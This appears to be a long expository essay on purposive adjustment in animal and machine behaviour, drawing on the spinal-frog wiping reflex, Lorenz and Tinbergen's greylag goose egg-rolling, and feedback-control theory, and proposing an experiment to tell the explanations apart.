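# Do rigid routines in animals and machines show flexible, purposive adjustment?

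## What would count as flexible, purposive adjustment

Animals and machines often act as though they were pursuing a goal, but this appearance sometimes disappears when their surroundings change. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson (1995) describe a pigeon that had learned to expect food whenever a small visual signal appeared, and that approached and pecked the signal each time. The rule was then changed so that any peck cancelled the food. The bird kept pecking and got nothing until the signal no longer attracted it. Once it stopped pecking, the food returned, and the bird began pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

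The pigeon's behavior after the rule changed makes it hard to believe that it had been pecking in order to eat, although anyone watching beforehand would have said so. Many useful behaviors in animals and machines raise the same doubt about whether the system adjusts what it does to the result or runs through a sequence that happens to suit its usual surroundings.

### Routines and what drives them

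A routine is a sequence of actions that normally produces a useful result and runs in much the same way each time. William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), mentions walking, buttoning and unbuttoning, playing the piano and saying one's prayers as things a person can do while thinking about something else. He also noticed that such acts achieve the same ends that the person pursues deliberately on other occasions. So an observer can infer very little from an act's usefulness about how much thought went into it.

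The function of a routine is the result for which natural selection or a designer favoured it, whether or not the system represents that result. A blink protects the eye even if the person blinking has never thought about dust. A clock's function is to tell the time, but *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) points out that its movement heads towards no particular final condition. The clock therefore has no purpose of its own, although its designer had one.

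Ethologists, the biologists who study animal behaviour, use the term "fixed action pattern" for an inherited, stereotyped movement that a specific stimulus sets off and that then tends to run to completion. *Rescheduling Behavioral Subunits of a Fixed Action Pattern by Genetic Manipulation* (2015) gives an insect shedding its old skin as a clear example. The feature of the surroundings that sets off the pattern is called its sign stimulus. A male stickleback in the breeding season attacks rivals, which have red bellies, and Niko Tinbergen found that it would also attack a very crude model of a fish as long as the underside was red. Ronacher (2019), in *Innate releasing mechanisms and fixed action patterns*, traces both ideas to the work of Tinbergen and Konrad Lorenz in the 1930s. They supposed that something like a filter in the nervous system picks out a few relevant stimuli from everything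 the senses deliver. An experiment in 1913 had already shown that sound alone can be enough to attract an animal, since female crickets approached a male's song when they heard it only through a telephone.

According to the ethologist George Barlow (1977), in *How Animals Communicate*, Lorenz claimed more about fixed action patterns than that they look stereotyped. He also held that a network in the central nervous system produces the movement, that no outside information steers it once it has started, that an animal becomes more likely to perform it after a while without doing so, and that experience hardly alters it. Barlow thought nobody knew how widely these claims held, and he considered "fixed" a particularly unfortunate word. In the measurements he collected, the standard deviation of a movement's duration was typically between 15 and 35 per cent of the mean. Some of that spread comes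 from combining different individuals, but the movements do vary. Barlow proposed the term "modal action pattern" instead, meaning a movement with a typical form and some variation around it.

Variation counts as adjustment when it keeps something else constant. Variation alone is not enough, since a worn machine also varies. Pellis, Gray and Cade (2009) tested for this kind of adjustment in *The Judder of the Cricket*. A male cricket in a contest with another male often judders, jerking his body quickly back and forth. The researchers filmed six pairs of males on a level floor and six on a floor tilted by 30 degrees. The crickets on the tilted floor had to use different postures and limb movements to avoid slipping, but their bodies stayed parallel to the floor, and most features of the jerk, including its distance and speed, were the same. Much of the variation that looks like sloppiness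 in a fixed action pattern may be compensation of this kind.

Three engineering terms describe whether and how a system compensates. In open-loop control, a system cannot use the results of a movement to correct it once it has started. Someone who throws a ball of paper at a bin, for example, cannot change its path after letting go. A cat's final leap on its prey works in much the same way. *Embodiment and Its Influence on Informational Costs of Decision Density* (2021) describes the cat as setting its landing point at take-off, so it misses if the prey moves unexpectedly. According to Rosenblueth and colleagues, a snake does not correct its strike either, because the movement is so fast that a signal from the eye would probably not have time to reach the muscles and change it.

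In negative feedback, a measured gap from a target causes action that shrinks the gap. Someone in a shower that is too cold turns the tap towards hot, feels the water, and makes smaller turns as it warms. In positive feedback, the response enlarges the gap. Suppose a couple share an electric blanket with a control for each side, and somebody has swapped the controls. One partner feels cold and turns up the heat, which warms the other's side. The other, now too hot, turns the heat down, which makes the first partner colder, so the first turns it up again.

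A loop designed to correct errors can end up magnifying them. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagined a machine that steers towards a moving light and overshoots. Each overshoot leaves a larger error on the other side, so the machine swings back harder, until it misses the light altogether. They saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, who sit still without obvious trouble but spill a glass of water when they try to drink, because the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth.

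These mechanisms can all produce the same behaviour when nothing goes wrong. The cat lands on the mouse whether or not it could have changed course. Studies of purpose therefore rely heavily on the changed-conditions test, an experiment or accident that alters the situation so that the usual routine no longer reaches its usual result. The most famous example is moving the cricket that a digger wasp has left beside its burrow. Heyes and Dickinson argue more generally that, because evolution has fitted animals to their normal surroundings, behaviour that involves no thought will look rational there, and an observer can tell the difference only where actions no longer have their normal results.

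### Descartes's test and James's test

The idea of judging a mind by where it fails is much older than the experiments. In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines that looked like human bodies and imitated human actions as closely as possible in practice, and he offered two tests for telling them from people, one of language and one of action. He argued that a builder could make a machine that cries out when touched in a certain place, but that it could not arrange words to reply sensibly to whatever people said in front of it. Machines might also do many things as well as any human being or better, but they would fail at others, and those failures would show that they acted "solely from the disposition of their organs" and without knowledge.

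Descartes based the action test on a difference between reason and bodily organs. Reason is "an universal instrument that is alike available on every occasion", while an organ needs a particular arrangement for each particular action. Life presents so many different occasions that he thought it "morally impossible" for a machine to hold enough arrangements to meet them all as reason does. In the vocabulary of the time, "morally impossible" meant impossible in practice, not self-contradictory.

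Descartes then applied the same reasoning to animals. Some animals are more skilled than people at certain tasks but show no skill at many others. If their skill came from reason, they would have more reason than any human being and would surpass people at everything. They do not, so he concluded that the skill must come from the arrangement of their organs, just as a clock made of wheels and weights keeps better time than a person can.

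Descartes's argument depends on two premises, and neither is secure. The first is that reason is a single all-purpose faculty, so that whoever has more of it in one area has more of it in every area. Someone who thinks an animal might reason a little, about a few things, need not accept this. The second, about how many arrangements one machine could hold, is a guess about engineering. Even without either premise, the argument is a useful warning that brilliant performance at one task is little evidence of what the performer would do at the next.

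James proposed a much less demanding test, which is whether something can change its path to reach a fixed end. Iron filings fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever and never pass round its edge. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet when nothing is between them, but if someone builds a wall there, he climbs it or finds another way round. He can vary his path indefinitely to reach her, whereas the filings follow a fixed path, and whether it leads to the magnet depends on accident.

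James's second pair of examples compares air bubbles with a live frog. Bubbles rising through a pail of water get stuck under an upside-down jar, although a slight detour would free them. A frog in the same position swims up, meets the glass, explores, comes back down and gets out under the rim. From such cases James concluded that the "mark and criterion" of mind is pursuing future ends and choosing the means to reach them.

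An animal can pass one of the two tests and fail the other. James's test is whether an animal keeps pursuing the same end when an obstacle appears, and the frog under the jar passes because it reaches its end by a changed route. The frog fails Descartes's test, which is about breadth, because it cannot hold a conversation or come close to coping with all the occurrences of life.

James's version is also ambiguous. The outward test is whether an agent's behaviour reaches the same result by different routes. But James explains this pattern by an inner cause, "the idea of the yet unrealized end", which helps to determine what the agent does. A torpedo that homes on a ship shows the outward pattern quite well, but few people would say it has ideas.

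James saw part of the difficulty in the next chapter of the *Principles*, where he describes three things that may happen to someone at a railway station. Their eye closes when a cinder enters it, their hands go out to break a fall, and they run for the train. Only the running involves consciousness of the purpose. Yet all three acts are appropriate to their ends, and James conceded that an observer who judged by appropriateness might find intelligence in all of them.

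### Five grades of adjustment

The question is hard partly because "adjusting means to ends" covers several quite different abilities. If we separate them, we can describe what an animal or machine did without first deciding what to call the behavior.

1. Correction within a movement. The system keeps to one course of action and trims it along the way, as a hand does when it carries a full glass. Negative feedback is enough for this. Some systems also extrapolate: a cat chasing a mouse runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be.

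2. Switching between built-in alternatives. When one way of reaching a result fails, another takes over, and both were available beforehand. A person whose nose is blocked starts to breathe through the mouth, and does not have to work anything out.

3. Change through trial and error. The system varies what it does and keeps what works. Someone with a stiff lock jiggles the key in every direction until it turns, and the next day starts with the jiggle that worked. Nothing in this requires an understanding of locks.

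4. Choice from knowledge of what an action brings and of how much the outcome is wanted. Psychologists call this goal-directed action. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) gives two conditions for it: the behaviour should reflect knowledge of the relation between the action and its consequences, and the agent should want the outcome at the moment of choosing. The contrast is with habit, learned action that a cue sets off whatever its outcome is now worth. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) has the example of Tom, who drinks a beer after work. If Tom drinks it to get drunk, another drink with the same effect would do just as well. If it is a habit, the time and place matter more than the effect.

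5. Weighing reasons as reasons. The agent treats a consideration as counting for or against an action, and can ask whether it is good enough. A woman with a headache who wonders whether it justifies missing a friend's dinner is doing this. So, in a small way, is the man in an argument that James reports from the German philosopher Liebmann. He says that twice four are two and at once recognises a mistake, whereas a clock that runs slow follows its mechanism as faithfully as an accurate one and has no standard of its own to fall short of.

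The grades describe performances, so a single creature can show several at once. Rosenblueth and colleagues observed that a person who decides to drink selects the purpose but not the muscle contractions, which follow automatically. The decision may come from knowledge and desire, while simple feedback steadies the hand.

Neighbouring grades can be hard to tell apart by watching behaviour. The frog that escapes from under the jar might be running through an inherited repertoire of escape movements, or it might be trying things out. A single escape won't show which, but a series of escapes might if the frog got faster. To separate trial and error from choice based on knowledge, an experimenter can use outcome devaluation, which means making a reward unwanted and seeing whether the animal stops working for it before it has experienced the work leading to the unwanted reward. If the animal keeps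 working, the result still needs careful interpretation, because *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) warns that it is not straightforward to show that an action is a habit.

The pigeon shows why learning alone does not place an animal high on the scale. Its behaviour changed with experience, but it seems to have learned whether the signal predicted food, and its pecking rose and fell with that. It did not learn what effect pecking had. Each time it held back and the food arrived, the food made the signal attractive again and the bird resumed pecking, whereas an animal choosing its means would have kept holding back.

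Writers disagree about which of these grades to call "purposive" and "rational". Rosenblueth and colleagues called a target-seeking torpedo purposeful and reserved "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Heyes and Dickinson require choice from knowledge, and withhold any explanation in terms of beliefs and desires until experiments show that the two combine rationally to produce the action. According to the blog post *setiya on intentional action* (2009), the philosopher Kieran Setiya requires still more, because he thinks an agent who acts intentionally must have something like a belief that she is acting for a reason. The post instead favours the view of Elizabeth Anscombe, who was willing to ascribe intentions to animals without language. Writers have also disagreed about the word "reason", which Descartes denied to animals, while David Hume, quoted in the Internet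 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, thought that "no truth appears to be more evident" than that beasts have it too. Butterfill's *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* argues that no one model fits every case of genuinely purposive action, so there are at least two kinds. If that is right, there may be no single threshold on the scale.

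## The brainless frog that wipes away acid

James's example of a frog that gets out from under a jar is awkward because the same escape had already been reported in a frog whose brain had been put out of action. Klein (2016), in *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog*, credits the observation to the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz, who described it in 1869. Goltz's frog must have kept some of its hindbrain, because a frog with only a spinal cord does not swim. But a frog with only a spinal cord still does something that looks purposeful. It wipes acid off its skin, and if it can't use one leg, it often uses the other.

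Physiologists prepared such frogs by cutting off the head or by pithing, which means pushing a needle in at the base of the skull to destroy the brain while leaving most of the spinal cord intact. The frog's remaining abilities depend on how much of the brain is left. A frog that has lost only its cerebral hemispheres jumps and swims when prompted but will not feed itself. If the cut falls below the medulla oblongata, the lowest part of the brain, the frog stops breathing and lies helpless when put on its back, but it can still wipe away acid. Researchers now call a frog in this condition a spinal frog.

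### Pflüger's experiment

In the 1840s, the usual explanation of wiping was that nerves from each patch of skin connect, in the spinal cord, with a particular group of muscles, so acid on the patch makes those muscles produce the wipe. Physiologists who thought that the cord had feeling replied that the movements suited their purpose too well to be produced this way. Eduard Pflüger, in *Die sensorischen Functionen des Rückenmarks der Wirbelthiere* (1853), agreed that the cord had feeling but thought their argument worthless, since a movement can suit its purpose perfectly without any awareness.

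Pflüger proposed a better test, which was to see whether a movement changes when circumstances make it useless. A mechanism is built only to run through its phases, so it will run through them in the same way even then. A willed movement is meant to achieve a result, so the animal will switch to a different movement when the first can no longer achieve it. Pflüger published this changed-conditions test nearly forty years before James compared Romeo with the iron filings.

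Pflüger collected several hundred large frogs from the waters around Berlin and worked in December and January, when decapitated frogs moved most energetically. He cut off each head below the medulla, laid the frog on its back and waited for it to recover from the shock. Then he put a small drop of acetic acid on the skin just above the inner side of the knee. The frog bent that leg, stretched the other, and rubbed the spot with the toes of the bent leg. Pflüger saw this 40 or 50 times, and the movements were always the same.

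He then cut off the lower leg of another frog and put acid on the same spot. The frog began as before, bending the thigh and moving the stump as though the foot were still there. Its movements became restless, and several achieved nothing. Quite often, though, it then stretched the injured leg, bent the other one, and wiped the acid away with the sole of the remaining foot. Sometimes it bent the injured leg much further than usual and rubbed the thigh against its flank. Not every frog succeeded. When one seemed to be making no progress, Pflüger pressed its good foot against the irritated thigh, away from the acid, and let go. The frog then brought that foot to the right place and wiped.

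Pflüger recognized that acid stays longer on a frog that can't reach it, and that the longer irritation might set off more reflexes. To test this objection, he repeatedly applied acid to the same spot on frogs with both legs intact, and they kept using the same foot until the skin no longer responded. This control is weaker than he thought, because an intact frog got rid of each drop before the next one came, while the injured frog had no relief and its foot never touched the skin. A mechanism that switches to a second kind of wipe when the first brings no relief would have produced both results.

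Pflüger concluded that the animal fragments he had worked with felt and willed. He thought consciousness exists wherever central nervous tissue is intact, in the spinal cord as well as the brain, and that cutting the tissue can divide it. He therefore held that a kitten with a severed spinal cord has two "souls", one in front that cries and bites and one behind that feels and wills independently.

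He also tried the test on a sleeping three-year-old boy. When Pflüger tickled one nostril, the boy always rubbed it with the hand on the same side. Pflüger then gently held the boy's left arm down under a pillow and tickled the left nostril. The left arm moved but could not get free, and the boy reached across with his right hand. Pflüger took this as evidence that sleepers, like headless frogs, are dimly conscious. But someone who doubts that sleepers are conscious could conclude instead that even humans can switch hands without consciousness.

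### Training, hot water and the insensible machine

The philosopher Hermann Lotze had argued, in an article that Pflüger quotes at length, that nature gives the body ready-made protective movements because the mind can't be relied on to invent them. His example was coughing. If you ask someone how to get an object out of the windpipe, they will probably think of surgery before they think of coughing. Pflüger replied that even if one useful movement is independent of the will, it doesn't follow that all of them are.

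After Pflüger's book came out, Lotze tried to explain the frog's change of leg. He suggested that experience had trained the frog's nervous system while it still had its brain, and that the trained mechanism could go on producing suitable movements after the intelligence had gone. But Klein points out that spinal frogs also cope with situations they can hardly have met before. If an experimenter lays one on its back, holds a leg straight up at right angles to the body and puts acid on it, the frog raises the other leg into the same odd position and wipes. This is strong evidence against a stock of separately practised movements, though it is compatible with a general mechanism, possibly inborn, for bringing a foot to wherever the skin is irritated.

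Goltz looked for a situation in which the brainless frog would fail. He put frogs in water and heated it slowly. An intact frog grew restless at about 25 °C and struggled to get out, but a frog without a brain sat still until the heat killed it. Goltz thought that an animal with any feeling would have tried to escape. Yet the brainless frog still responded to acid on its skin as the water warmed, so it was not simply paralysed.

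George Henry Lewes, an English critic and physiologist who was Pflüger's main ally, suspected that the heat had dulled the frog's sensitivity. *Effects of Temperature on Reflex Action* replied that slowly heated water is a very slight stimulus and acid a very strong one, so it is no surprise that only the acid works. The letter added that in the later stages of heating the frogs also reacted less to chemicals. If so, the frog's stillness is poor evidence about feeling, since a weak stimulus and a failing spinal cord might account for it. It is better evidence about flexibility, because the frog had several ways of dealing with acid but none of dealing with slowly heated water.

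T. H. Huxley accepted that the wiping was purposive but denied that it involved any mind. *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (Huxley, 1874) describes a version of the experiment in which the frog's spinal cord is cut across the middle of the back. If someone holds the leg the frog would normally use, it will "by and by" bring the other leg across its body and rub with that. Huxley thought a whole frog able to reason could not act more purposively, but he still called this one "a mere insensible machine".

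Huxley reasoned from human injuries. A man with a severed spinal cord feels nothing when someone burns or pinches his feet, yet his legs draw up vigorously if someone tickles his soles. If the lower part of a man's cord is not conscious, Huxley argued, a frog's probably isn't either. He admitted that logic could not refute someone who claimed that the severed cord was conscious but could not report it, since the man who says he feels nothing is speaking with his brain. But Huxley saw no reason to believe in a consciousness that never showed any sign of itself.

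He then used the frog to extend the argument to whole animals. A frog without the front part of its brain will sit on a person's hand, and if the hand turns slowly, the frog climbs over the edge one leg at a time until it sits on the back of the hand. Huxley reasoned that if machinery could do this without consciousness, it might also do everything a frog does in its natural life, and that Descartes would have been glad of the evidence. In the same address he compared the consciousness of animals to a locomotive's steam whistle, which has no influence on the engine, and then argued that the same is true of human beings.

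Lewes expected the brainless frog to show whatever outward sign of will anyone might pick. He concluded that either both frogs have a will or there is no reason to credit the intact one with it. James, in the *Principles*, saw that the argument works equally well in both directions. One can "level up" from the intelligent behaviour of the whole animal to a conscious spinal cord, or "level down" from the mechanical cord to a mechanical brain, and he thought the two sides could argue this way for ever.

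According to Klein, no experiment ended the dispute, and physiologists came to side with Huxley because research that looked for reflex mechanisms flourished. The reflex theory then ran into trouble. Chirimuuta (2021), in *Reflex theory, cautionary tale*, reviews findings that even supposedly simple reflexes, such as the knee jerk, change with posture and attention, and that the area of skin where a dog's scratch reflex can be triggered shifts from day to day. Pflüger's argument had assumed that a mechanism would link one spot on the skin to one fixed movement. Real spinal mechanisms are less rigid than that, so a change of movement does not rule out a mechanism.

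### How a spinal cord can aim

The modern experiments measure how the wipe changes when the target moves. In *The Spinal Frog Takes into Account the Scheme of Its Body during the Wiping Reflex*, Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman (1980) irritated the skin near the end of a frog's foreleg, electrically or with a chemical, while the frog lay on a flat surface or hung in the air. They placed the foreleg in different positions, so the same patch of skin was in different places relative to the body. The hind leg first moved to an intermediate posture, the same one wherever the foreleg was. It then straightened at every joint except the hip, whose angle depended on the foreleg's position. So the spinal cord must combine information about which patch of skin is irritated with information about where that patch is.

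The frog's aim is good but incomplete. Sergio and Ostry (1993), in *Three-dimensional kinematic analysis of frog hindlimb movement in reflex wiping*, cut the spinal cords of seven bullfrogs at the first vertebra and placed tiny pieces of acid-soaked paper at eight positions on the back, with about ten trials at each position for each frog. They used markers on the leg to record its movement 400 times a second. The frogs placed the foot further forward when the paper was nearer the head, but they did not move the foot sideways to match when the paper was further to one side. The wipe still removed the paper because a different part of the foot met it. Someone who saw only the successful wipes would have overestimated the frogs' aim.

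Experimenters have also interfered with the wiping leg itself. Berkinblit, Feldman and Fukson reported in 1986 that a spinal frog can still wipe accurately with its knee immobilised, because the other joints compensate. In later experiments, researchers disturbed the leg mid-wipe, and the ankle still reached its usual final position. It did so even after they cut the leg's sensory nerves, although the recovery was weaker. Sensory feedback therefore helps, but some of the correction must come from the muscles themselves.

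Muscles can do this because they behave somewhat like springs. A swing door with a spring on each side returns to the middle whichever way someone pushes it, without anything measuring the error. Similarly, if the cord activates several muscles in fixed proportions, their pulls balance at one position of the leg and draw the leg towards it from anywhere else. *Convergent force fields organized in the frog's spinal cord* (Giszter, Mussa-Ivaldi and Bizzi, 1993) reports this pattern. The researchers passed small currents into the grey matter of the cord while a clamp held the frog's ankle, and measured the force on the ankle with the leg in various positions. The forces converged on a single equilibrium point. The researchers could use these measurements to predict the movement of the free leg in 75 per cent of trials.

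A few such patterns can produce many movements if the cord combines them. Suppose one pattern gives a force F₁(x) when the ankle is at position x, and another gives F₂(x). If the cord activates both, with strengths a and b, the total force is aF₁(x) + bF₂(x). The leg settles where this total is zero and any displacement produces a force back towards that point. Changing a and b moves the resting point, so the cord does not need a separate program for each place the foot might have to go. But the forces don't always add. *Spinal primitives and intra-spinal micro-stimulation (ISMS) based prostheses*, a 2015 review, reports exceptions in 15 to 20 per cent of stimulation trials, in which one pattern overrode the other.

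Kargo and Giszter (2000), in *Rapid Correction of Aimed Movements by Summation of Force-Field Primitives*, tested whether this kind of addition operates in real behaviour. They put obstacles in the path of a wiping leg and studied how the leg's movement was corrected to get round them. According to the 2015 review, the corrections fitted the same rules of combination. A spinal frog's leg can therefore get round an obstacle, unlike James's iron filings.

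None of these studies repeated Pflüger's amputation, but they help explain his result. Sergio and Ostry list the forms that wiping normally takes in spinal frogs, including one in which the opposite hind leg bends and cleans the irritated one. The movement that Pflüger took for a newly chosen means was therefore probably already in the frog's repertoire. On the scale set out earlier, the change of leg would then be a switch between built-in alternatives, and correction within a movement would help each wipe reach its target. The trigger for the switch is less clear, but continuing irritation is plausible.

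Pflüger's restless frogs made several useless movements before finding a good one. This may also have been trial and error, but showing that would require evidence that a frog with a missing foot gets quicker with repetition, which Pflüger does not report. The frogs that succeeded after he guided the good foot to the thigh may have learned something, or the new starting position may just have made the right wipe easier to trigger.

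The experiments on aiming undermine Pflüger's inference from the change of leg to a will, though they do not refute his view that the cord feels the acid. A spinal frog reaches the same end by different means, as James's test requires, but the circuits involved require no idea of the end and no understanding of why one leg would work better than the other. Using varied means may therefore not be enough to show reason.

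## The greylag goose and the missing egg

A frog with only a spinal cord can switch legs when one leg can't reach the acid, but a greylag goose with its whole brain seems to have only one way of bringing an egg back to its nest, and keeps to it even when it fails. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen described the behaviour in *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938), and it became the standard textbook example of a fixed action pattern. The result textbooks usually mention is that if someone snatches the egg away while the goose is pulling it in, the goose carries on pulling as though the egg were still there.

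However, part of the movement stops when the egg disappears. Lorenz and Tinbergen were trying to separate that part from the rest, and their results make the goose a less straightforward example of rigidity than people usually assume.

### How the goose retrieves an egg

Psych Web's *The Contributions of Konrad Lorenz*, which draws on a 1973 textbook by Bermant and Alcock, describes how a goose on its nest retrieves an egg it sees outside. Before reaching for the egg, the goose looks away, looks back, and moves its head towards it in several short, quick movements. Then it stretches its neck out fully and approaches in a low waddle that it uses at no other time. When the underside of the bill touches the egg, the neck muscles quiver and the neck slowly contracts, rolling the egg towards the nest. The egg tends to roll off to one side, so the goose moves its bill from side to side to keep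 it on course.

The sign stimulus for egg retrieval is crude, so geese also try to retrieve golf balls and doorknobs. When Lorenz put a model egg the size of a football beside a nest, with a normal egg next to it, the bird struggled with the model and neglected its own egg. Psych Web reports the ethologist Aubrey Manning's suggestion that larger eggs are usually healthier, which would make a preference for size useful. Giant eggs never occur in nature, so geese have not needed an upper limit on this preference.

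Lorenz returned to the experiments forty years later in *Vergleichende Verhaltensforschung* (1978), his textbook of ethology. An object too large jammed the movement, and the goose could not get it home by walking backwards instead. The goose lifted an object off the ground if it was too light, while an object even slightly too heavy stayed where it was.

Lorenz thought the failure with heavy objects was especially revealing, because a goose's neck is very strong. Geese tear firmly rooted plants out of lake beds, and a goose can pull a tablecloth off a table along with a full teapot and other crockery. The goose was therefore strong enough to move a slightly heavier object but did not pull harder. Lorenz concluded that the force of the pull is fixed to suit the weight of a goose egg.

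### The pull and the steering

Lorenz and Tinbergen thought two processes were running at once. One was an inherited movement of the neck and head along the bird's midline, which drew the egg towards the nest. The other was a taxis, a movement that a stimulus steers.

Lorenz compared this arrangement to an ocean liner, where the engines drive the ship and the navigator steers it. The navigator can order the engines to stop, reverse, or run at half or full power, but can't change how their parts move together. Lorenz thought the goose's steering could similarly direct the bill without changing the form of the pull.

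To separate the two processes, the experimenters waited until a pull had started and then quickly removed the egg in the direction it was already moving. The goose's bill continued to the nest, where the movement ended with a weak rolling of the eggs inside. The film showed no sideways movements during these empty pulls.

Removing the egg ends all contact with it, so this test alone can't show what normally causes the goose's sideways movements. The movements were also absent when the goose was given a small cube, which sat firmly on its lower jaw and did not slip. Contact alone was therefore not enough to cause them. Lorenz concluded that the goose makes these movements when it feels the egg slipping to one side.

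The experimenters also laid a bundle of reeds at an angle across the egg's route, so that the egg rolled off in the wrong direction. The goose followed the egg with its bill and tried to get round it and push it back on course. This is correction within a movement, the lowest grade of adjustment, so even this textbook routine is only partly rigid. The goose appears to ignore what happens to the egg in its forward pull, but to respond continuously in its sideways movements.

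The goose also responds to failure on a longer timescale. Psych Web reports that if the egg escapes, the goose returns to the nest, sees the egg still lying outside, and repeats the whole movement. The egg outside the nest is still a sign stimulus and would set off the movement again even if the goose had no record of the last attempt, so the repetition need not be persistence towards a goal. The goose also tries the same method again, whereas Romeo, in James's example, finds another way round the wall.

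### How fixed is the fixed part?

Egg retrieval as a whole does not meet Lorenz's criteria for a fixed action pattern, because the sideways movements depend on how the egg is moving at each moment. The forward pull fits the criteria much better.

Dividing behaviour into components suited Lorenz's general theory. Brigandt (2004) explains in *The Instinct Concept of the Early Konrad Lorenz* that Lorenz believed there were no transitions between instinctive components and those based on experience, either in an animal's development or in evolution. On that view, behaviour that looks partly instinctive and partly flexible must be a mixture of separate parts. The egg-rolling study seemed to show that an experimenter could separate such parts, although the flexible part in this case was steering by touch, which need not involve learning.

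Other ethologists doubted that the instinctive parts were as constant as Lorenz said. In 1974 Wolfgang Schleidt, a former colleague of Lorenz's, published *How "Fixed" is the Fixed Action Pattern?* Ethologists already knew that these patterns can vary in intensity. In 1977 Barlow published measurements of their variability and proposed the term "modal action pattern".

In response to this kind of evidence, Lorenz agreed that the behaviour we see varies, but he thought that differences in intensity and continual small steering corrections hid a movement that was itself constant. He gave the example of walking, in which the nervous system produces a regular pattern of steps, adding to or subtracting from each step to suit uneven ground.

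A defender of fixed patterns could explain away any awkward variation as steering, but this can be tested in the goose. An empty pull has no egg to steer, so if Lorenz was right, a series of empty pulls at similar intensity should vary much less than a series of pulls with an egg. If empty pulls varied just as much, the pull itself would be variable. We can't tell from Barlow's figures which is true of the goose, because they come from many kinds of movement.

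In *The Emergence of Instinct*, Gary Cziko objects that a goose that always made the same movement would succeed only if every retrieval took place under identical conditions. But eggs roll different distances from the nest, and the ground between is uneven. Cziko concludes that the goose must vary its behaviour both between retrievals and within each one.

The sideways movements, which Cziko's description of the goose leaves out, are part of the answer to this. They do not deal with distance, or with bumps that call for a stronger pull. One command could still bring in eggs from several distances if the neck muscles settle into the same final posture from any starting point, as a frog's leg muscles do under a constant command. Bumps are harder to explain, because if the force is fixed, an egg in a deep enough rut should stay there however often the goose pulls at it.

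### The control-theory objection

The famous result has another possible explanation. William Powers, who applied control engineering to psychology, argued that animals act to keep what they perceive close to a desired value. *Fixed Action Pattern*, an online demonstration that refers readers to a 2002 article by the psychologist Richard Marken, applies this idea to the goose. On this account, the goose controls the pressure of the egg against its bill. It moves its head to keep the egg pressing there, which rolls the egg back to the nest.

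In the demonstration, a person moves a computer mouse to keep a cursor on a target. Without warning, the program cuts the connection between the mouse and the cursor. For some time, the person keeps making the movements that would have kept the cursor on target, and so does a computer model that works entirely by feedback. A feedback system acts for as long as it senses a gap, in this case between the cursor and the target. The gap remains after the connection is cut, so the system keeps acting even though its actions no longer affect the gap.

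So the goose carrying on without the egg does not prove that the pull is open-loop. But the demonstration contains no measurements of geese, and its account of the goose has to fit Lorenz and Tinbergen's other observations.

A control system could easily make the goose stop its sideways movements but keep pulling when the egg disappears, so this difference does not refute the control explanation. To keep the egg centred, the goose would need to correct any difference in pressure between the two sides of its bill. With no egg, there is no difference to correct, so the sideways movements would stop. To keep the egg pressed against its bill, the goose would need to maintain a certain amount of pressure. With no egg, the pressure is zero, as far below that amount as it can get, so the goose should keep pulling.

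The observations about weight also fit the idea that the goose controls pressure better than one might expect. Such a goose would feel the right amount of pressure as soon as it pulled against an object too heavy to move, so it would have no reason to pull harder. A very light object would give too little pressure, and the goose might pull so strongly that it lifted the object. The observations with heavy objects do count against the idea that the goose controls the egg's progress towards the nest. A goose doing that would pull harder when the egg got stuck, and Lorenz's geese were strong enough to have done so.

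Speed is where the two explanations come apart. Suppose the goose moves its bill at a speed v that depends on how far the pressure p falls short of the wanted pressure r, so that v = k(r − p). The number k says how strongly the goose reacts to a shortfall. Suppose also that the egg resists more the faster it rolls, so that p = cv. Combining the two equations gives the speed with the egg in place:

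v = kr / (1 + kc)

Without the egg, p is zero and v = kr, which is faster by a factor of 1 + kc. If kc is 9, for example, the goose keeps the pressure at 90 per cent of what it wants while the egg is there, and its bill should move ten times as fast once the egg is gone. The increase would be smaller in a real goose, which has slower reactions and weaker muscles than the modelled one. But a goose that controlled pressure well should still speed up noticeably when it lost the egg.

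Lorenz wrote that the form of the pull does not vary in the slightest once it has started. If that is accurate, it is evidence against close control of pressure. But his description gives no speeds, and even a completely fixed pull would probably get slightly faster without an egg to push. Measuring that change in speed would require good film. *Ethologie der Graugans* (1950), a film of greylag behaviour that includes egg retrieval, was shot in 1937 at 20 frames a second, so a change lasting a fifth of a second would span only four frames.

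The person with the mouse carries on "for some time", whereas the goose carries on all the way to the nest. Controlling pressure alone would not explain why the goose heads for the nest, so the control explanation needs something else to set the direction and the stopping point. That could be another feedback loop, perhaps one that uses the position of the neck. The goose might then correct errors in its posture throughout the pull while ignoring the egg, and removing the egg would not reveal this because it tests only the loops that depend on the egg.

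### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would disturb the egg without removing it. Lorenz and Tinbergen had already tested the steering this way by using reeds to push the egg off course. Testing the pull would require disturbing the egg along the line between the goose and the nest.

An experimenter could put a model egg on a low track with a small motor, a pressure sensor and a fast camera. Halfway through randomly chosen pulls, the motor would move the egg slightly away from the goose's bill or push it back against the bill. If the goose controls pressure, its bill should speed up when the egg moves away and ease off when the egg pushes back, so the pressure should hardly change. If the pull is fixed, the bill should keep to its usual path and the pressure should change by the full amount expected without any correction.

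The result could be expressed as a single number:

C = 1 − (observed change in pressure) / (change expected if the bill kept to its usual path)

A value of C near 1 would mean that the goose cancels almost all of the disturbance, and a value near 0 would mean almost none. A value in between would be harder to interpret, because springy muscles can resist a disturbance without sensory signals. The experimenter could repeat the test after numbing the bill with a local anaesthetic. If C stayed the same, the muscles would be responsible, and if it fell to zero, the goose must have been using touch.

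Feeding an animal a false signal in this way can reveal more than removing it. Lorenz describes an example from Horst Mittelstaedt's work on praying mantises. A mantis turns its head to look at its prey before striking. Pads of bristles on its neck register how far the head has turned. When Mittelstaedt cut the nerves from the pads on both sides, the mantis hit prey straight ahead but struck too far to the left when the prey was on the right. One could conclude that the mantis aims by adding the signal from its neck to the signal from its eyes.

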